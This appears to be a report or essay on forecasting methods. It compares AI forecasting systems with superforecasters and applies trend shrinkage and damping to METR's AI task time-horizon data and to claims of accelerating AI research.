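AI systems also do well in contests that anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

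These contests mostly compare bots with people or with other bots, so they don't measure how much better either is than a simple rule. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is useful if a bot doesn't take it too far. In the spring contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to No. Forecasting a 0% chance of Yes on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. A constant 30%, close to Metaculus's usual share of Yes answers, would have scored 0.22.

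Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts professional forecasters' Brier scores about 0.13 better than a constant 50% forecast, which implies a score of around 0.12. If that estimate holds for these questions, their skill score against the 30% rule is about 0.45, so the bots are tying with people well ahead of the base rate.

### Forecasts of when AI would catch up

The institute also published trend forecasts of when AI would match the superforecasters on ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the gap was 0.020 in Brier score and that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. Their fitted line reached parity in November 2026. In early 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of superforecasters, experts and members of the public, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the results. The table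 scores the forecasts as if parity arrived with the July 2026 announcement.

| Forecast | Made in | Parity expected | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the Brier score | October 2025 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Straight line in the Brier score, newer data | March 2026 | March 2027 | 8 months |
| Straight line in the Brier Index | March 2026 | May 2027 | 10 months |
| Superforecasters on the panel (median) | February 2026 | 2028 | about 1½ years or more |
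| Experts on the panel (median) | February 2026 | 2030 | about 3½ years or more |
| Public on the panel (median) | February 2026 | 2033 | about 6½ years or more |

The October line was closest, and its 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028 contained the outcome. The later lines used more data but had larger errors. The lines from March differ by two months only because they use different scales, and a path that is straight in the Brier score is curved in the index. A no-change forecast of the gap would have implied that AI never catches up.

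The October success was partly luck. The institute had fitted the line mainly to models given basic prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity used search and combined several models. The October post also gave separate dates for data-series questions (June 2026) and market questions (March 2026), both earlier than the overall date. If the same models had set the record on all three measures, the overall date would have fallen between the other two. AI matched the superforecasters on data series in May, a month early, and on market questions in July, four months late.

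The panel was also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, which is harder than matching it, and the July evidence shows only a probable tie. Several superforecasters on the panel expected an early date for reasons that had little to do with skill. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The new human round could make the date of parity earlier or later, which would change the size of every error in the table.

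Extending the trend in the Metaculus scores would have given a worse forecast for spring 2026 than assuming no change or taking the average. A straight line through the first four contests falls by 3.5 points per quarter and gives about −30. A no-change forecast from the fourth contest gives −20, and the average of the four is −14.5. The actual score was −1.25. The confidence intervals of the first four contests were about 20 points wide, so their apparent decline was mostly noise and, by the drift-to-noise rule, not worth extending. None of these rules could have predicted the break between mid-2025 and early 2026, when the scores improved.

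AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, as people did in the 2022 tournament. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A system can therefore match the best human forecasters on average across many subjects and still share their errors about AI progress.

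### Baselines for a leaderboard

ForecastBench already calculates most of what is needed to compare its systems with simple rules. Dominus recommends drawing the score for the shown market price as a line on the leaderboard. The next table adds the baselines needed for the data-series questions.

| Baseline | Forecast it submits | What a system adds if it beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Shown price | The price in the prompt | Something beyond its prompt |
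| Current price | The price when the system answers | Something beyond a newer price |
| Base rate | Share of yes answers for that type of question | Knowledge of the particular series or event |
| Drift and noise | Φ(μ√τ/K), with an allowance for error in the estimated drift | Something beyond the series' own history |

A system with web access can gain 1.3 index points on market questions by replacing a ten-day-old price with a new one. Publishing both the shown price and the current price would separate this gain from forecasting skill.

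These lines would not change the order of the leaderboard, but they would show which systems are above zero. Vaticinus's preprint shows that, when everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score shifts every score by the same amount. The preprint suggests separately publishing how much each group of systems adds to the market price, because single-system estimates are too noisy to rank.

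Reporting scores separately for each horizon would also help, since the drift baseline is nearly useless at one week and strong at five years. An average over all horizons would hide a system's failure to account for long trends, especially while only short-horizon questions have resolved.

The institute could test whether one system beats the market price by naming the system in advance and scoring it only on questions from later rounds, which for Cassi would be those released after July 2026. Cassi's current lead is 0.022 in Brier score, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.040. If that lead is real, a similar number of new questions to those already scored would probably be enough to confirm it.

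## How much weight to give a trend, with AI capability as the example

The table lists the eight cases compared so far. Its second column gives the average yearly change divided by the typical size of a year's unpredictable change, where the data allow an estimate.

| Case | Drift relative to noise | Past record | Horizon tested | What drives the series | Best simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
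| Currencies and prediction-market prices | Near 0 | 44 months for currencies in 1976 | Days to 12 months | Traders act on any foreseeable change | No change |
| Business and economic series in competitions | Low for monthly data, higher for yearly | Varied | 1 month to 6 years | Many causes, mostly unknown to the forecasters | Damped trend, by a modest margin |
| Epidemics | High, but the sign changes | Weeks to months | 1 to 4 weeks | Each infection leaves fewer people to infect | No change around peaks, trend elsewhere |
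| Global temperature | 0.2 to 0.3 | Over a century | 10 to 20 years | Carbon dioxide stays in the air | No change for most of the 20th century, trend since about 1990 |
| Costs of energy technologies | 0.67 for solar modules | 5 to 33 years | 1 to 20 years | Factory production and research | Trend, but no change for coal |
| Aircraft speed and processor clocks | High until the break | 62 and 8 years | 9 to 15 years | Engineering, until heat set a limit | Trend before the break, no change after it |
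| Questions put to experts | Varied | Long for economic data, short or none for rare events | 1 to 5 years | Varied | Trend for economic data, base rates for rare events |
| AI task time horizon | About 5 | 7 years | 3 to 19 months | Spending on training and research | Trend |

The ratio of drift to noise predicts in most cases whether a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation will be more accurate. It fails for epidemics and machine performance, where the drift was real and easy to measure but then ended. A forecaster therefore has two reasons to distrust a trend, each with its own correction. The measured rate may be a poor estimate of the true rate, or the true rate may change.

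### Shrinking the estimated drift

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the full trend and no change. Multiplying the estimated drift by a weight w between 0 and 1 gives a forecast in between. The estimate misses the true drift μ by a random error with variance K²/m, where K is the noise and m the number of past changes. The expected squared error of the shrunken drift is therefore

(1 − w)²μ² + w²K²/m.

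The first term is the cost of shrinking a real trend, and the second is the cost of passing on noise. The sum is smallest when

w = μ²/(μ² + K²/m).

If the drift is t standard errors from zero, the weight equals t²/(t² + 1). That is 0.5 at one standard error, 0.8 at two and 0.9 at three. The trend and no-change forecasts tie at one standard error. The next table applies the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates, with drift and noise in yearly log changes.

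| Series | Drift | Noise | Past changes | Standard errors from zero | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 12.7 | 0.99 |
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 78 | 8.8 | 0.99 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 3.8 | 0.94 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| US nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 19 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| US corn | −0.02 | 0.17 | 33 | 0.7 | 0.31 |

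Milk and corn both got about 2% cheaper a year. The milk trend deserves almost full weight because milk costs hardly strayed from it, while the corn trend deserves less than a third. The cost of DNA sequencing fell eight times as fast as that of solar modules, but the two trends deserve about equal weight because the sequencing record is short and noisy.

Shrinkage improves only slightly on the better of the two simple rules. For corn, the expected ten-year error is 0.56 with shrinkage, 0.57 with no change and 0.61 with the full trend. For solar, shrinkage improves on the full trend by less than 1%. It mainly helps forecasters who cannot tell which rule is better avoid the worse one.

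The weights in the table are a little too high because they use estimated drifts. Subtracting K²/m from the square of each estimate corrects for this and lowers solar's weight to 0.93 and corn's to zero. Shocks that carry over from one year to the next, as they seem to in technology costs, would lower solar's weight at long horizons to about 0.89.

A forecaster can also shrink a trend toward something other than zero, such as the average trend of similar series. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. They cite a study of new medicines with only 13 weeks of sales data, in which averaging the growth of similar products cut the error by 43% compared with a standard marketing model. The method depends on choosing the right comparison. In 2022 there was almost no cost data for green hydrogen, so any forecast of its cost depended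 mostly on whether the forecaster thought it resembled solar panels or nuclear plants.

### Damping as a chance that the trend stops

Shrinkage offers no protection against a well-measured trend that stops. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that growth ends for good. The chance that the trend is still running in year i is (1 − h)ⁱ, so the expected change after τ years is

μ × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^τ].

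This is the damped trend from the forecasting competitions, with φ equal to 1 − h. If h is 10%, five years of growth count as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or about 3.7 years. At any forecast horizon, the total stays below nine years of growth.

The damped forecast is an average of possible outcomes, and the actual outcome may be far from it. If growth has a 10% chance of stopping each year, there is a 73% chance of three full years of growth, a 10% chance of none, a 9% chance of one year's worth and an 8% chance of two. The average is 2.4 years' worth, which gives the smallest expected squared error. For horizons of up to six years, the median outcome is the full trend, so forecasting without damping gives the smallest expected absolute error. Someone planning for the outcome needs the whole range of possibilities.

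By this formula, a no-change forecast beats the trend when expected growth is less than half of what the trend predicts. This happens when the yearly chance that the trend stops is above 50% for a one-year forecast, 31% for a three-year forecast, or 13% for a ten-year forecast.

One way to choose h is Laplace's rule of succession. After a trend has continued for n years, the rule puts the chance that it stops in the next year at 1/(n + 2). This gives about 11% for the AI time horizon, which METR has traced back to 2019, and less than 2% for the solar price record from 1956 to 2013. The rule also gives less than 2% for the air speed record in 1965, just before it stalled, because it depends only on how long the trend has lasted. Forecasters should therefore treat the result as a starting value and raise it if they know the trend is approaching a limit.

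### The task time horizon over one and three years

METR's record time horizon at 50% success rose in four steps from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Adjusted for METR's change of task suite, that is 5.2 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.7 months. METR's updated figure for the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

The four steps' departures from a steady pace also give a rough estimate of the noise, which puts K at about 0.44 a year, against a drift of 2.3. The shrinkage weight is then 0.98. It would be about the same for the slower rate that METR first published, a doubling every seven months since 2019, if the noise was similar. Correcting for sampling error therefore changes little, and the result depends mainly on the choice of past rate and the chance of a break.

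The next table is in hours and starts from 40 in September 2026. All rows except those for no change and the plain trend include the 0.98 weight.

| Forecast | 1 year, doubling every 7 months | 1 year, every 3.6 months | 3 years, every 7 months | 3 years, every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30% yearly chance of a stop | 90 | 200 | 240 | 1,300 |
| 20% yearly chance | 100 | 240 | 390 | 3,300 |
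| 10% yearly chance | 110 | 310 | 690 | 10,000 |
| Plain trend | 130 | 400 | 1,400 | 41,000 |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the highest figure is about 20 years of one person's work, and the lowest three-year figure, apart from the no-change forecast, is about six weeks. Over one year, the choice of past rate matters more than the chance of a break. Switching from the seven-month rate to the recent one triples the plain-trend forecast, while a 30% chance of a stop halves it. Over three years, both matter a lot.

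The 10,000 hours in the last column is an average that is unlikely to occur. At the recent rate, the horizon in September 2029 would be 40 hours if growth stopped at once, about 400 after one year of growth, about 4,000 after two and about 40,000 after three, and none of these is close to 10,000. If growth has a 10% chance of stopping each year, the probability of the last outcome is 73%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

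Four steps is a small sample, and the estimated rate depends only on the first and last values. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were really 20 hours, the doubling time over those 19 months would be 4.5 months, and the plain trend's three-year forecast would fall from about 36,000 hours to about 4,800.

The highest values are also the least certain. METR (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in version 1.1 of the suite had measured human times. It re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimated human times as one reason not to take the latest figures literally.

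A trend based on few data points can still give the better forecast. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, from only six data points. METR later estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for the period since 2023. Forecasters who disregarded the six points and assumed a seven-month doubling time made forecasts that were too low.

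The damping formula also assumes that a trend can break only downwards. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that growth stops and a chance u that its rate doubles. The expected rate is then multiplied by 1 − h + u each year, because a doubling adds as much as a stop removes. If h and u are equal, they cancel, and the best forecast of the logarithm is the undamped trend. The AI time horizon has roughly doubled its growth rate once since 2019 and has not stopped growing, so this record gives no reason to damp the trend. The reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as a known limit on the inputs.

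Training runs need money, computing power and data, and a trend that depends on an ever larger share of any of them cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5% of a company's computing power and this share quadruples every year. It reaches 20% after one year and 80% after two, and then cannot quadruple again. The chance of a slowdown is therefore small in the first year and close to certain in the third, so a constant h is too high at first and too low later. Data may set a similar limit, because reinforcement learning needs many tasks with a clear test of success.

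Finally, a test may stop measuring progress accurately before the trend ends. METR considers its older tasks reliable up to 16 hours, and every forecast in the table, including no change, is above that. Only longer tasks, like those of Kinniment and colleagues, can test these forecasts. When models reach the limit of what a test can measure, their results level off, which would make a no-change forecast look accurate even if the models were still improving. A forecaster can avoid some of this by stating in advance which test will settle the forecast and how to settle it if that test breaks down.

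### The view that steady trends deserve trust

Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic who asks how anyone can know that solar modules will keep getting cheaper and that coal will not. They answer that every technology has its own story, but that the trends persist even when the forecaster doesn't know that story. They accept that trends break, but argue that the breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. They put the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

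The costs of solar power and batteries support extrapolating steady trends, as does the AI time horizon since early 2025. Aircraft speeds and processor clock speeds are the main evidence against it. Energy modelers, who did worst at forecasting solar, had added limits for which Way and colleagues could find no evidence. The limit on clock speed, however, came from a known relation between voltage and heat. A forecaster who wants to depart from a steady trend should therefore be able to name the limit and say roughly when it will take effect.

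Some forecasts of AI progress require more than this because they extend an acceleration, as Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year does. The evidence for the acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the reported doubling of pace at Anthropic, and writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

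Even the low end of that interval is an acceleration, but one observed change in the growth rate is not enough to estimate how noisy such changes are. The record of steady technology trends is of little help here, because Farmer and Lafond tested constant rates. Publicly released models do not show the same doubling on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but METR measured unreleased models at one company, so both findings could be true.

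*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the compounding argument into steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence strongly supports the first step but supports the second less, because a company that has doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments may still run short later. Some of the speed-up also came because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable.

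### The view that forecasters should be conservative

The forum post *Generalizing from One Trend* gives two classic examples of failed extrapolation. The 1999 book *Dow 36,000* predicted that US share prices would soar, shortly before they fell. In 1968, Paul Ehrlich extrapolated population growth and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but food production grew along with the population. The post advises against relying on one trend while ignoring others that will interact with it.

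A commenter on the post replies that the forecast about share prices was reasonable and the mistake was being certain of it. The Dow Jones index did pass 36,000, in November 2021. The example is also weak evidence about technology, because a recent rise is least useful for predicting the next one when the series is the price of a traded asset.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a more exact version of the view in their Golden Rule. For AI, several of their guidelines apply:

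- Use the longest valid record. This favours the seven-month doubling time over the recent one.
- Damp a trend when the series is unstable, or when the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. A three-year forecast of the time horizon passes the second test, with seven years of data, but a ten-year forecast does not.
- Demand evidence from anyone who says that things are different now.
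- Keep the trend if its causes are strong and likely to persist, as they advise for Moore's Law.

The guidelines conflict in this case. The longest record gave much worse forecasts of the time horizon in 2025 and 2026 than the recent rate did. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones, which is evidence of a change. The longest record gave better forecasts of technology costs, but the five-year trend forecast solar power generation better than the 30-year trend did. A compromise is to average the logarithms of the two rates, which for the time horizon gives a doubling every 4.8 months and a plain one-year forecast of about 230 hours.

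The conservative view is best supported by the forecasting competitions, where damping the trend helped on most kinds of series, and by currencies and epidemics. It has done worst in AI, where forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected slow progress on MATH and MMLU, and Cotra's median for the end of 2026, only slightly above the long-run trend, was too low by September. For a three-year AI forecast, a conservative forecaster can reasonably put the chance that the trend stops at 10% to 20% a year. A no-change forecast would require that chance to be above 31%, and nobody has shown evidence that it is that high.

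### The view that capability grows fast and its effects slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Starting from this delay, they ask how to make testing faster, for instance with computer simulations. Their paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new methods can take decades to spread in fields where safety is critical.

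This view combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that capability itself grows unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents conduct research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up, but Epoch cautions that these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can most easily train models against an automatic check. A forecaster should therefore give a time-horizon trend less weight for work that needs judgment than for tasks a computer can check.

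The other claim is that even real capability takes time to change the economy. A fixed delay would not be enough to support it, because usable ability that follows test ability by a year and a half still grows at the same rate and only reaches each level later. Naam found that test-based horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google differed by factors of 33 and 41. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those gaps amount to a delay of 18 or 19 months. For the *AI 2027* scenario, his ratios were 111 and 114. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, which would mean that usable ability is growing more slowly than test ability.

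OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks point the other way on the growth rate. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the 50% horizon on these tasks grew about 3.7-fold in those seven months, doubling in less than four months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam's comparison covers a shorter period and a higher reliability, where impossible tasks distort the result most. But OpenAI's staff may also have learned which tasks to hand over, which would exaggerate the rise.

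Solar power gives the longest test of the wider claim. The price of modules had been falling for almost 60 years by 2015, when solar supplied only about 1% of the world's electricity. Someone who had forecast its spread from its falling price would have been decades early. But its share rose to about 7% by 2024, and forecasters who assumed in those years that it would spread slowly were wrong. Supersonic flight, by contrast, never became common. The technology worked, but airlines bought only a few Concordes. Slow adoption is therefore a good forecast while a technology is still too expensive or unreliable for most uses, but not once it becomes cheaper than the alternatives.
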